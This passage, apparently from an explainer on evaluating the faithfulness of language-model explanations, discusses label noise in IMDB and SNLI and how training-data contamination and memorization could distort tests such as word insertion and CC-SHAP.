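These accuracies leave little room for improvement. People who checked the labels disputed or overturned enough of them that a model scoring much above 97% or 98% on IMDB, or 96% on SNLI, would be agreeing with labels that look wrong. Madaan and colleagues read 40 errors that the largest Llama 3.1 model made on a similar dataset and found some ambiguity in every one.

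Higher accuracy also changes what the insertion test measures. A weak model may switch its answer because of an irrelevant adverb, and its explanation fails the test if it omits that adverb. A strong model will mostly switch when the inserted word changes the correct label, as "blue" did. Any sensible explanation of the new label mentions that word, so a strong model can pass the test even if its explanations are no more faithful than a weak model's.

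### What the models may have seen in training

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, where both datasets have been available for years. A model that has memorized an example can give the right label without working it out, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tested for data contamination by giving a model the beginning of an example and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. The datasets identified as contaminated for GPT-4 did not include IMDB or SNLI.

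Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models themselves and could search the training text, so they have direct evidence of how much SNLI overlaps with it. They marked an example as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in that text. With a low threshold, a large part of SNLI counted as contaminated, but the models scored no better on the whole dataset than on the examples without overlap.

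They suspect that the matches come from the premises, which are photo captions from an older public collection. The search could hardly find anything else, because hypotheses average 8.3 tokens and many are too short to contain a sequence of eight. It would miss many of them even if the training text contained all of SNLI with its labels. The lack of any gain in accuracy is better evidence against memorized labels, at least for the larger of the two models. The smaller model had not yet learned the task and did no better than guessing. Such low accuracy would be surprising if it had memorized many labels, but it is not evidence about bigger models with longer training.

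So researchers have shown contamination only in some of the text of SNLI, in two models, with no effect on the models' scores. More is likely, because anyone can download SNLI with its labels and e-SNLI with its explanations. The IMDB reviews come from a public website, where they appeared next to the star ratings that determine the labels, so a model could have learned a review's rating without encountering the dataset. But none of these studies shows that a current model has memorized the labels of either dataset or the explanations in e-SNLI.

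If a model had, the effect would differ from test to test:

| Test | Probable effect of a memorized label | Probable effect of a memorized human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a word | The answer changes less often, so the test finds fewer failures | The explanation leaves out the new word, so it fails |
| Correlation with the shift in probability | Shifts become smaller and harder to tell apart | Mentions no longer follow the shifts, so the score falls |
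| Building a new pair from the explanation | The new pair is unfamiliar, so its label may differ and the explanation fails | The same, even if the explanation is a good one |
| CC-SHAP | The answer depends on the words by which the model recognizes the pair | The explanation depends on the same words, so the score rises |
| Simulatability | Little change | The wording reveals the label, so the score rises |
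| Redacting an IMDB review | The model may recognize what is left and still answer, so the explanation fails | Does not apply, since IMDB has no human explanations |

Memorization has its most misleading effect on CC-SHAP. A model that recognized a pair by an unusual word and reproduced both the label and the explanation from memory would look highly consistent, even though the explanation would describe reasoning that never took place. In the insertion test, the two effects shift the score in opposite directions, so a normal score would not rule out memorization. A tester could check for memorization by writing new pairs from photo captions that are not online, running the same tests on them, and comparing the scores with those on SNLI.
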